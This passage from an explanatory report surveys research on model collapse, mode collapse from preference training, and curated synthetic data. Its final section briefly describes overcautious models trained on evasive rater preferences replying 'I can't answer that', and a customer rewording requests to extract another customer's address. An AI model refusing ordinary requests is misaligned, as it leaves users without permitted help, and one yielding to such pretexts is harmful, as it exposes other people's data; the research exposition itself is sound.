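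Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared the two methods in experiments and then looked for a mathematical explanation. For the explanation, they fitted a linear regression, which predicts an answer as a weighted sum of inputs, to $T$ examples with $d$ inputs each. They then used the fitted model to produce new answers, added random noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and fitted the next model. The test error after $n$ rounds is

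$$E_{\text{replace}} = C\,n, \qquad E_{\text{accumulate}} = C\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} \le C\,\frac{\pi^2}{6}, \qquad C=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}$$

The formula for replacement comes from earlier work by Elvis Dohmatob and others. Under replacement, each round adds its full noise to the noise from earlier rounds. Under accumulation, batch $i$ is only $1/i$ of the training data when it arrives, so its noise moves the fitted weights only $1/i$ as far and adds $1/i^2$ as much squared error. The sum of the $1/i^2$ terms never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64.

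Accumulation also gives later models more data, which alone could explain the benefit. To check this, Gerstgrasser and colleagues considered a third method that discards the old data but makes each synthetic dataset as large as the accumulated one would be. The table gives each method's error as a multiple of the first model's error.

| Rounds | Replacement | Replacement with growing datasets | Accumulation |
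|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

More data slows the growth in error, but only accumulation puts a limit on it.

The researchers trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. Average loss on test stories rose in every chain where generated text replaced the earlier data, and stayed level or fell where it was added to that data. Replacement did more damage at a lower temperature, a setting that makes a model favour its most likely tokens. These results are consistent across the models, but TinyStories is an odd choice of original data for studying rare cases. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories, so anything those models tend to leave out was already missing.

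The most relevant evidence comes from image generators rather than language models. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained them on photographs of celebrities' faces and kept those photographs in the training data as they added generated images. This greatly slowed the rise in error but did not stop it. The generated faces still differed in major ways, such as gender, but no longer seemed to include some less common features, such as glasses and accessories, even though the original photographs remained in the training data. This is weak evidence because the researchers judged it from sample images and did not count glasses.

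Nobody could have predicted the missing glasses from the mathematical result, because the inputs in the regression chain stay the same in every round and only the answers change. For the shop, that would mean keeping every customer's message and having a model rewrite the replies. No message can disappear that way, so a limit on the chain's error doesn't show that unusual messages would survive if the model wrote the messages too.

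Later theoretical work has extended the limit and found exceptions. Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the $\pi^2/6$ Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, derived the same bound for a wider family of statistical models. Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, proved that accumulation can prevent collapse even as the share of real data approaches zero, under standard assumptions and with enough samples per round. They also built examples that violate those assumptions, in which collapse happens arbitrarily fast even though the old data is kept. They call them artificial, but the examples still rule out a general guarantee.

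### What a small share of synthetic data does

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a conclusion that seems to contradict the case for accumulation. They found that synthetic data making up as little as 1% of a training set can stop larger and larger training sets from improving a model. For a linear regression with a great deal of data, the test error is approximately

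$$E \approx B + V + p^2\Delta$$

where $B$ and $V$ are the ordinary errors of a model trained on limited data, $p$ is the synthetic share, and $\Delta$ is the mismatch between the rule behind the real answers and the rule behind the synthetic ones. More data shrinks $B$ and $V$. It leaves the last term alone if the synthetic share stays fixed. The mismatch plays the same part here as the cost $d$ in the rough model of classifiers above.

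The size of the last term depends heavily on the share of synthetic data. At 50%, a quarter of the mismatch remains as error, compared with a hundredth at 10% and a ten-thousandth at 1%. So the 1% figure is correct for unlimited data, but in practice the harm would not be noticeable until the other errors had become equally small.

The two papers disagree mostly because they make different assumptions about the generator. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' regression, the synthetic answers are wrong only because of random noise, so larger batches produce better generators and the mismatch shrinks. Dohmatob and colleagues hold the mismatch fixed. Their assumption better fits a generator that is consistently too polite, or always writes as if a parcel will turn up, because generating more text doesn't correct a consistent error. Both theories assume that real and synthetic data have the same distribution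 of inputs and differ only in their answers, so neither covers a dataset that lacks certain kinds of message.

Dohmatob and colleagues also found that the mismatch can harm larger models more, though this effect may reverse once a model is large enough relative to the data. They confirmed the general pattern by training GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model, on short stories. As with TinyStories, the original stories came from a language model, in this case Mixtral.

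### Why average loss can hide lost tails

Researchers also disagree because they use "model collapse" to mean different things. Schaeffer and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the accumulation paper, read 28 earlier publications and found eight definitions. Three concern a rise in average loss on real data: any rise, a catastrophic rise, or a rise without limit. The others are shrinking variety, a change in how much extra data helps, the loss or blending of whole groups of data, the loss of tail data, and the appearance of invented data unlike anything in the original.

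Researchers using different definitions of collapse have drawn opposite conclusions from the same chart. It shows an image generator's error doubling by the fifth round of retraining and then levelling off. The researchers who ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the chart as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

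Only the definition of model collapse as the loss of tail data matches the early stage that Shumailov and colleagues described. It is also the definition that matters for edge cases. Average loss is a poor test for this kind of collapse. If unusual messages make up 0.1% of the tokens in a test set, and retraining makes a model slightly better at ordinary messages and much worse at unusual ones, its average loss can still improve.

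| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on ordinary messages (99.9%) | 3.000 | 2.996 |
| Loss on unusual messages (0.1%) | 4.000 | 8.000 |
| Average loss | 3.001 | 3.001 |

Loss here is the average of $-\ln p$, the quantity inside the perplexity formula. A rise from 4 to 8 means that the model now gives each token of an unusual message, on average, about 1/55 of its former probability ($e^{-4}$). These reductions multiply across the dozens of tokens in a typical message, so the model has practically stopped writing such messages, even though the average loss over all messages is unchanged to three decimal places.

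Most of the evidence that accumulation is safe consists of average losses like the one in the bottom row. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge this, and they knew of no work that connected the other definitions to the choice between replacement and accumulation. They expect no catastrophic rise in average loss, since developers don't delete existing internet data after each training run. They do expect real tail data to be lost, though they can't say how much or how quickly. The first prediction has good support, but the second is closer to an informed guess because few experiments count rare items one by one, as a study of medical records can.

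Schaeffer and colleagues also reinterpret the original experiments. They show that in the Gaussian theorem, the growing distance from the original distribution comes from the drifting mean, even though the variance does vanish. Their argument that the OPT-125M chains did not lose their tails is less convincing. It rests partly on perplexity, which rose and then levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's, by their reading of the 2023 version. But average perplexity can level off even if the tails are lost, and the later models did shift towards text to which the first model gave high probability. Without a count of what was missing, the experiment gives reason to suspect that tails were lost but doesn't settle the question. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (December 2025) notes that the field still has no general definition of collapse.

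### One real example in every round

In *Lost in Retraining*, Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025) found that a single real example per round can prevent collapse, even when the number of synthetic examples is unlimited. According to ICTP, Marsili's institute, a later version with Di Sarra as a fourth author appeared in *Physical Review Letters* in 2026. King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI data cannibalism* connected the result to systems such as ChatGPT.

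The proof covers exponential families, a class of fairly simple distributions including the Gaussian, the Poisson distribution (used for counting events) and weighted coin tosses. Fitting one by maximum likelihood requires only a fixed list of averages from the data. With only synthetic data, the expected value of each average in the next round equals its current value. The averages therefore drift randomly, with nothing correcting them towards the true values, until they reach an extreme they can't leave, such as a coin that always lands heads. The same process removed the receipt messages.

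A real example pulls the averages back. The pull gets weaker as the number of synthetic examples grows, but so does the random wandering, and the two shrink at the same rate. In the long run, the probability that the chain has parameters $\theta$ is therefore proportional to

$$e^{-2m\,D(q\,\|\,\theta)}$$

where $m$ is the number of real examples added in each round and $D(q\,\|\,\theta)$ measures how far the model is from the true distribution $q$. The number of synthetic examples doesn't appear at all.

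A calculation with their formula shows that avoiding collapse is much easier than estimating rare cases accurately. Suppose a model learns only how many receipt messages to expect in a batch of 100 messages. The true average is 0.01, or one message in 10,000, as before. Each round adds the count from one real batch to a very large number of synthetic counts. The estimate never gets permanently stuck at zero, and its average over time is correct. But about 89% of the time, it is less than a tenth of the true value. To keep the estimate typically within 10% of the true value, each round would need about 5,000 real batches, which would include about 50 receipt messages. In this calculation, real data keeps the estimate for a rare case accurate only if the case appears in that data fairly often.

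Jangjoo and colleagues found that a prior, an assumption about the parameters that the fitting method combines with the data, can also prevent collapse. But for the Poisson distribution, the average still fell to zero with one common prior, while including one real example per round prevented this. A prior can also replace one bias with another, because the chain then settles near the assumption, which may not be near the truth.

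The researchers offer the result only as a starting point for studying large neural networks, which have so many parameters that the proof's assumptions don't fit them. The result is not evidence that one real customer message would keep a shop's synthetic data realistic.

### Models that learn from each other

In practice, a model's training data is likely to include text from several other models, which could help if those models have different gaps. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026), in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, tested this with pairs of small models. One model in each pair trained on science questions and the other on school maths problems, and both also trained on the same collection of books. In each round, both models wrote new text in response to prompts from their own datasets. The researchers pooled that text and trained both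 models again on a mixture of the pool and the original data.

The table shows average losses for a pair of Llama 3.2 models with 1 billion parameters after 15 rounds. Lower losses are better.

| | At the start | Only original data | Half synthetic | All synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science model on science | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Maths model on maths | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Science model on maths | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
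| Maths model on science | 3.7 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

When half the training data was synthetic, each model improved considerably at the other's subject and lost almost nothing at its own. Models of two other sizes showed the same pattern. Synthetic data can therefore add coverage when the model that generates it has learned something that the model trained on it has not.

The exchange also made the models more alike. Vu and colleagues used embeddings to measure how similar the two models' answers were. On science prompts, similarity rose from 0.73 to 0.88 when half the data was synthetic, and fell slightly to 0.70 when the models trained only on original data. Some of the rise came from both models learning the science questions. Still, because the models now differ less, each further exchange gives them less new material to learn from.

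The models benefited because each was deliberately started without the other's subject. Commercial models may have more similar gaps. Hamilton and Mimno's four story-writing models came from four developers, yet their stories drew heavily on the same eleven words. If every model that writes for the shop tends to invent polite customers, pooling their messages won't produce many hostile customers. Vu and colleagues measured average loss on whole subjects and did not check for rare questions within them.

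*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyzes larger networks of models mathematically. Some models in these networks are unstable: they receive no information from a stable source and so drift without limit. Another model collapses if there is a path to it from an unstable one, even through several other models. A model can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing if all its sources are stable. This agrees with the classifier experiments, where one round of synthetic data often reduced accuracy somewhat, but there was no loop to compound the reduction. A stable source can still have gaps, though, and a model trained on it will probably inherit them.

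### How much of the web models have written

Shumailov and colleagues were mainly worried about models that learn from a web full of earlier models' text. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) estimates how common such text has become. Pew ran 490,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training, through Open Pangram, an AI-text detector. In July 2026, about 10% of the pages showed signs of AI writing or editing. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, over a third did.

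The second figure is less reliable because, as Pew Research Center explains, only 10% to 15% of pages include a date in their code, and these are not a random selection. Detectors also make mistakes. In early 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT, the detector already flagged 1.1% of pages on .com domains. But Pew reports that this share rose to 3.8% in early 2024 and 9.4% in early 2026, which an error rate of about 1% can't explain. The share on .edu and .gov domains stayed at around 1%.

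The web as a whole therefore looks much more like accumulation than replacement. Most pages show no sign of AI writing, and developers can go back to archives from before 2022. Someone who needs recent text is worse off, because synthetic pages make up a much larger share of it.

Deliberate use of synthetic data probably has a greater effect than accidental use. The K2 Team chose to make about 45% of its corpus synthetic. In Dohmatob and colleagues' formula, a 10% synthetic share leaves 1% of the mismatch as lasting error, whereas a 45% share leaves about 20%. This comparison is rough because it assumes the synthetic text is equally good in both cases, and the K2 Team designed its data much more carefully than most people write web pages. It also ignores selection between rounds, when people or judge models choose which outputs to keep.

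## Preference judgements that favour typical answers

Selection also happens during the training of a single model, before anyone retrains it on its own text. A base model is hard to use for generating data because it is trained only to continue text. Given a request for a customer complaint, it may continue with a second request. Developers therefore usually generate synthetic data with an instruction-tuned model, which is the same model after further training on example answers and, in most cases, on preference data. The further training makes the model much easier to direct, but it can also cause mode collapse, in which the model gives only a few of the most likely answers where many are possible.

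### A bonus for familiar answers

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of this tendency to raters' typicality bias, which is their preference for familiar answers. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have seen before and to trust text that is easy to read.

As a measure of how typical an answer is, Zhang and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability that the base model gives it. For a given prompt, answer $y$ then has the score

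$$r(y) = u(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

where $u(y)$ is the answer's real quality, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the base model's probability for it and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. (They also include a noise term, but it depends only on the prompt and so doesn't affect which answer wins.)

If $\beta$ is again the strength of the penalty for drift, here measured from the base model, the goal of preference training can take another form:

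$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The right-hand side is largest when the tuned model's probabilities are proportional to the denominator, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. Inserting the biased score turns the bonus into a power, because $e^{(\alpha/\beta)\log \pi_{\text{ref}}}$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\alpha/\beta}$. The best tuned model is therefore

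$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{u(y)/\beta}$$

If several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them. Training then raises the base model's probabilities to the power $1+\alpha/\beta$ and rescales them to total 100%. Any positive bias makes this power greater than one, so training shifts probability from unlikely answers to likely ones, even if the reward model and the training algorithm work perfectly.

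Suppose the shop's base model writes customer messages in their true proportions, raters consider all three sorts equally good, and $\alpha$ is half of $\beta$, so the power is 1.5. Raising each share to that power changes the clear messages from 0.70 to $0.70^{1.5} \approx 0.586$, the incomplete ones from 0.25 to 0.125, and the hostile or self-contradictory ones from 0.05 to 0.011. After rescaling, the shares are about 81%, 17% and 1.5%.

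This calculation treats each sort of message as a single answer. But the formula applies to individual answers, so a sort that comes in many rare variants loses more of its share. If the clear messages came in ten equally common variants, the incomplete ones in 25 and the hostile ones in 100, the hostile share would fall to about 0.5%.

To estimate $\alpha$, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. The answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, both with a margin of 0.07.

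These estimates are good evidence of a preference for probable text, but some of that preference may be reasonable. A well-organized answer can be both more probable and more helpful than a muddled one that is equally correct.

The estimates also can't go straight into the formula, because it uses the log-probability of a whole answer and Zhang and colleagues measured log-probability per token. For an answer of 100 tokens, 0.57 has to be divided by 100, which gives 0.0057. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) says that developers usually set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1. If one point on the rating scale equals one unit of reward, the power would then lie between about 1.06 and 1.6, so a power of 1.5 is possible but near the top of that range.

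### Other reasons for narrow output

Slocum and colleagues put the blame on the penalty itself. Reward models normally assume that if a share $p$ of raters prefers one answer to another, the two scores differ by $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Training divides the scores by $\beta$, so if the base model found both answers equally likely, the tuned model's odds of giving the preferred one are

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

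With $\beta$ at 0.1, an 80/20 split among raters becomes odds of about a million to one in the tuned model. In the shop example, suppose 60% of raters want the reply to "it still hasn't come" to ask for an order number, and 40% want it to guess which order the customer means. The tuned model would ask for the number about 98% of the time, even if the raters had no typicality bias.

Slocum and colleagues propose fixing this by splitting the penalty in two, with one term that rewards variety and another that keeps the text likely under the base model. At one setting of the variety term, the model would match the raters' 80/20 split. In their experiments, a setting between that one and ordinary training worked best, because quality fell as variety rose. Matching the raters exactly isn't always desirable, since some of their disagreement is error.

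The two explanations are compatible, but neither accounts for all of the narrowing. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems by a 70-billion-parameter model from the Tulu 3 family at successive stages of training. Variety fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after training on example answers, and then to 10.8% after preference training. About 70% of the loss therefore came before preference training. The example answers could still have reflected raters' tastes indirectly if preference-tuned models wrote them. Other models wrote example answers for Olmo 3.

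Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found a similar pattern with a simpler test. They told models to choose at random between options with stated probabilities, such as 70% for A and 30% for B, and repeated each request 200 times. They scored the results by total variation distance, the share of the probability that would have to move to match the target. For OLMo 2, an earlier model in the Olmo series, the distance grew at every stage:

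| Stage of training | Average distance from the target |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 |
| After example answers | 0.321 |
| After preference training | 0.411 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 0.442 |

Extra training by itself doesn't seem to be the cause. A coding version of Qwen2.5, trained on trillions more tokens of ordinary training data, scored 0.168, slightly better than its base model's 0.203. The instruction-tuned version scored 0.540.

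### How similar the answers are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) used requests from real chatbot users, which are a more typical use of a language model than random choices between A and B. They collected about 26,000 requests that have many reasonable answers, chose 100, and had each of 25 models answer every request 50 times. They then compared the embeddings of each model's answers to the same request. For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the average similarity was above 0.8, on a scale where 1 means identical.

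Answers from different models were nearly as alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced identical ones.

Jiang and colleagues used answers to unrelated requests as their baseline, and these had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two sensible answers to the same request will share a topic and vocabulary. They instead measured pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, such as comparing time to a river and to a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains, but much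 less than the original baseline suggested.

Neither group has a human baseline, which is a serious gap because people have compared time to a river since antiquity and might do so nearly as often as models. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers through a crowdsourcing site, but discarded them because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

For rare cases, the spread of ideas matters more than average similarity. The original version of *Artificial Hivemind* described the metaphors about time as two clusters, rivers and weavers. When Schaeffer and colleagues examined answers from 43 of the original models, 90.2% contained a river and only 3.3% contained anything related to weaving. The rest used dozens of other comparisons. One idea dominated, but the models also produced less common ones without any special prompt.

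Prompts can shift that balance. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings on twelve topics. One rewording told the model that it was a poet known for startling images. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. But the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise, so the prompts may have spread answers across existing ideas more than they added new ones.

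Jiang and colleagues revised their paper in October 2026. They now describe the unrelated answers as a guide to the scale rather than a matched baseline, and present training as part of a solution, along with changes to how people use the models.

Tuned models' answers don't always vary less than people's. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) compares the probability that two answers from a model match with the probability that two people's answers match. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers vary less than people's, and a ratio below 1 means they vary more. On three large opinion surveys, three of four small tuned models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, while the fourth started close to 1.

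For computer programs, Skobelev and colleagues measured structural similarity instead of exact matches. The ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, and both Qwen models wrote more varied programs than people did. Some of that variety may be worthless, because the human programs had all passed their tests, while the models' programs only had to be valid Python.

Further training on human answers moved the ratios towards 1 from both sides. With more than about 3,000 survey answers, every median was within 10% of the human level. Training on fewer answers could move a ratio away from 1, and on one survey it raised the ratio for the model that had started near 1 to 2.22.

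The ratio can be near 1 even when the rare answers are missing. The probability that two of the shop's real messages are the same sort is $0.70^2+0.25^2+0.05^2 = 0.555$. If a generator dropped the hostile messages and kept the other two sorts in proportion, the probability would be 0.612, a ratio of 1.10. If it swapped the shares of clear and hostile messages, the ratio would be exactly 1.

### Asking for several answers with their probabilities

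If tuning has made rare answers unlikely without erasing them, a different request might bring them back. In what Zhang and colleagues call verbalized sampling, the user asks the model for, say, five answers and the probability of each. They reason that a tuned model still gives its most typical response, but the most typical response to this request is a varied set of answers. The user can also ask only for answers with a probability below a set limit, such as 10%, and lower limits produced more variety.

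With verbalized sampling, Tulu 3 kept 66.8% of the base model's variety after preference training, compared with 23.8% with ordinary requests. For stories opening with "Without a goodbye", ordinary requests repeatedly led to a plot about a woman called Elara who had vanished from her bed, while verbalized sampling led to stories about an email from an old friend, the last star going out, and a DJ collapsing in the middle of a song.

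For jokes, asking for several answers may add more variety than asking for their probabilities. People rated the variety of pairs of jokes on a scale from 1 to 4. Jokes requested one at a time scored 1.83, those requested as a plain list of five scored 2.93, and adding probabilities to the list request raised the score only to 3.01. For stories, requesting a list hardly increased variety, but adding probabilities did.

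Zhang and colleagues also tested the method for generating synthetic training data. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote 1,000 competition maths questions with each type of request, and another model, Qwen3-32B, wrote worked solutions. The researchers then trained three small models on each set and tested them on three public collections of maths problems.

| How the generator was asked for questions | Average accuracy after training |
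|---|---|
| No synthetic training data | 32.8% |
| One at a time | 30.6% |
| Five at a time | 34.3% |
| Five at a time, with probabilities | 36.1% |
| The same, with repeated requests for five more | 37.5% |

Training on questions written one at a time left the models worse than no training at all. Training on a thousand questions from the same generators, answered by the same model, raised accuracy when the request encouraged variety. The gain is real for maths problems, but it is less certain that it would carry over to unusual customer messages, because the test problems came from standard collections and Zhang and colleagues did not score rare types separately.

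It is also unclear what the stated probabilities refer to. Ordinary requests to name a US state mostly produced California and Texas, but when Claude 4 Sonnet gave probabilities for all fifty, they closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of web text. The stated probabilities recover what the model learned in pre-training impressively well, but web text is a poor guide to the messages a shop receives.

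Jang and colleagues studied the difference between describing a distribution and sampling from it. GPT-4o picked A in all 200 calls when told to pick A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and it switched to B when the percentages were swapped. When asked for a random number from 1 to 100, it picked 42 in 78% of calls, and when told to avoid 42 it usually picked 37. Reasoning step by step didn't help, because the procedure still needed a random number from the model. But when the researchers asked for the whole distribution in a single answer, the average distance from the target fell from 0.52 to 0.03.

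The 0.03 is less remarkable than it looks because the prompt had already stated the distribution. A better test used 100 questions from American opinion surveys, where GPT-4o had to know or guess how people had answered. The usual method, describing an invented respondent in each call and adding up the replies, gave a distance of 0.46 from the real results. Asking once for the overall distribution reduced the distance to 0.22, a large improvement, but more than a fifth of the probability was still on the wrong answer options.

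For cases where a developer needs separate replies, Jang and colleagues varied the order of the options and the wording of the question between calls, which reduced the error by 21%.

For the shop, the prompt "make 5% of the customers hostile" would probably fail if each call produced one message. It would be safer for a program to pick 5% of the calls at random and explicitly request a hostile message in those, much as attribute-based prompts do.

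### Retraining on selected outputs

The power of 1.5 in the shop came from one round of preference training. If each round starts from the previous round's model, and raters judge typicality by that model, the powers multiply, so three rounds give $1.5^3 = 3.375$. That could happen with a judge model that developers update each round, but human raters would probably keep their old sense of what is typical. The bonus would then be based on the original base model in every round, and the power after three rounds would be only 2.5.

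| | Clear | Incomplete | Hostile or self-contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| One round | 81% | 17% | 1.5% |
| Three rounds, fixed sense of typical | 93% | 7% | 0.1% |
| Three rounds, updated sense of typical | 97% | 3% | 0.01% |

These figures assume that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ never change, that raters keep judging all the messages equally good, and that nobody adds real data. If each round restarted from the original base model, the power would stay at 1.5.

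Selection can have the same effect without a reward model or preference training. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Midjourney, an image generator that offers four pictures for each prompt. Users enlarge the one they like, and the enlarged pictures have ended up in a public dataset that can be used to train later models.

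In the mathematical version, a model produces $K$ candidates and a person picks one, with a probability proportional to $e^{r(x)}$, where $r(x)$ is the candidate's score. The next model learns only from the picks. When $K$ is large, each round changes the probability of $x$ to

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}\!\left[e^{r}\right]}$$

so anything that scores below average shrinks. After $t$ rounds, the starting probability has been multiplied by $e^{t\,r(x)}$ and rescaled, which is exactly what preference training does with $\beta = 1/t$. More rounds are therefore equivalent to a weaker penalty. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the variance of $e^{r}$ across the model's outputs eventually vanishes, leaving only outputs with the highest score. Unlike the loss of rare cases through finite sampling, this happens even with unlimited data.

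In theory, continuing to add real data or selecting by more than one preference can prevent this. Suppose the shop's judge gives clear messages a weight $e^r$ of 1, incomplete ones 0.7 and hostile ones 0.5. A second judge has the opposite preferences, with weights of 0.5, 0.7 and 1. The table applies the formula to each arrangement.

| | Clear | Incomplete | Hostile or self-contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|
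| Real messages | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| First judge, 1 round | 77.8% | 19.4% | 2.8% |
| First judge, 10 rounds | 99.0% | 1.0% | 0.007% |
| First judge, 20% real data each round, long run | 86.2% | 12.1% | 1.7% |
| Each judge makes half the choices, long run | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The row with two judges illustrates a result from Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*. They prove that if two scoring rules favour clearly different outputs, and the process uses each rule a fixed share of the time, a model can retain both groups indefinitely. But the share of outputs outside those groups still shrinks towards zero. In the shop, the incomplete messages disappear because neither judge ranks them first, even though neither ranks them last.

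Falahati and colleagues' proof requires such in-between outputs to do worse than average in every round, and small changes can break this condition. If both judges gave incomplete messages a weight of 0.8 instead of 0.7, every message would eventually be incomplete under the same formula. Adding judges prevents collapse onto one judge's favourite but doesn't guarantee coverage.

Variation among raters is not enough to prevent convergence either. In *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) represent differences between raters and changes of mind by giving each candidate's appeal its own random variation. These variations average out to a single overall score for each output. Without reference data, the model still converges on whatever has the highest overall score, and a small change in the scores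 can lead to a very different result.

Mixing in reference data, such as the original human data, makes the outcome more stable. For a finite number of candidates, K, the guarantee given by Zhao and colleagues requires a reference share above $(K-1)/K$, which is 75% when raters choose among four. Smaller shares may work too, as 20% does in the shop example, where raters choose from a very large pool. Real data also keeps a minimum share of rare cases in the training set. If a fifth of every training set is real and 5% of the real messages are hostile, at least 1% of the training set will be hostile.

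Accumulating data does not guarantee such a lower limit if the synthetic part keeps growing. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a chain of Gaussian distributions that keeps all its old data, including the original real samples. With 200 new samples per round and no selection, the paper's formula implies that the chain retains about 99% of the original variance on average. If each round adds only the samples closest to a fixed target, the variance shrinks to zero.

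Qiao and colleagues focus mainly on organizations that check synthetic data against a small and unrepresentative sample of their own. For example, a shop that has sold only kettles might reject a realistic message about a sofa. They propose that several organizations combine their reference data into a shared standard without exchanging the raw records. In their tests, this reduced the loss of variety.

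All of these models take the scores as given, but a judge model's scores may not reflect what people want. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers, and 25 human comparisons for each of 500 pairs. Scores from reward models and judge models matched the average human rating less closely when raters disagreed or considered the answers about equally good. If a judge model consistently scores one of two answers higher, repeated selection will remove the other, even if people like both equally.

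Part of that drop in agreement is probably a statistical effect. Answers of similar quality have similar average ratings, which leaves less variation for any judge to predict. Strong disagreement between raters also tends to pull averages towards the middle of the scale. A fairer test would compare the judges with a single human rater predicting the other raters' average on the same answers.

### Five rounds of instruction tuning

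In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied a training loop closer to what developers do. They started with human-written training questions and five open models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. In each round, the current model wrote new questions, GPT-5 mini checked the answers, and the researchers added the results to the existing data. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on everything collected so far, so any narrowing had to come through the data.

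Average scores did not show how individual skills changed. Luo and colleagues used a statistical method from education research to infer which skills a model had mastered from the questions it got right and wrong. After training on accumulated synthetic data, Llama 3 8B improved at some school maths skills it was already good at, such as handling data and money, but got worse at some of its weak ones, including algebra and scheduling. This pattern would appear if a model mostly wrote questions of the kinds it handles well.

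Their remedy, KITE, counters that tendency in two steps. It first identifies weak skills and has the model write questions about them, while boosting less likely words. It then keeps questions to which the model gives several different but plausible answers, and drops those where its answers all agree or vary wildly. The table shows average accuracy on four reasoning tests after five rounds.

| Model | Before training | Human data only | Human data plus Self-Instruct | Human data plus KITE |
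|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 59.5 | 60.7 | 60.0 | 61.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 46.3 | 47.5 | 46.7 | 48.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 71.1 | 71.9 | 71.5 | 72.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 57.2 | 58.5 | 57.6 | 59.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.5 | 44.6 | 43.9 | 45.2 |

Every model did worse when ordinary self-generated questions were added than when it was trained on the human data alone, though still better than before training. Models trained with KITE scored roughly 0.7 to 1 point higher than those trained on the human data alone. The differences are small but consistent. When Luo and colleagues extended one run to nine rounds, the scores kept rising, but more and more slowly.

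Targeting weak skills was the most important part. Without it, Llama 3 8B scored 43.2, slightly below where it had started. So selection between rounds doesn't have to favour typical material if someone chooses a rule that favours something else. GPT-5 mini's checking also brought in outside knowledge, so the models were not improving entirely on their own. Luo and colleagues did not repeat the skill-by-skill diagnosis after using KITE, so it is unclear whether algebra and scheduling recovered or the higher averages came from other skills.

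## Safety training on answers written by models

Someone who wants to misuse a model can keep rewording a request until it works. In the shop, a customer might ask the agent for another customer's address, then claim to be a courier, then hide the request in a long story. Real logs contain few such messages, so developers have to create many of their safety examples. For each example, a model can write the harmful request, the answers to it, and the label that marks one answer as better.

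### Labels from written principles

Using a language model to label safety comparisons largely began with *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), an Anthropic project. Anthropic had earlier paid people to compare answers to harmful requests. These raters tended to reward evasive answers, and models trained on their choices often gave replies such as "I can't answer that". Bai and colleagues replaced the raters with a language model that applied 16 written principles.

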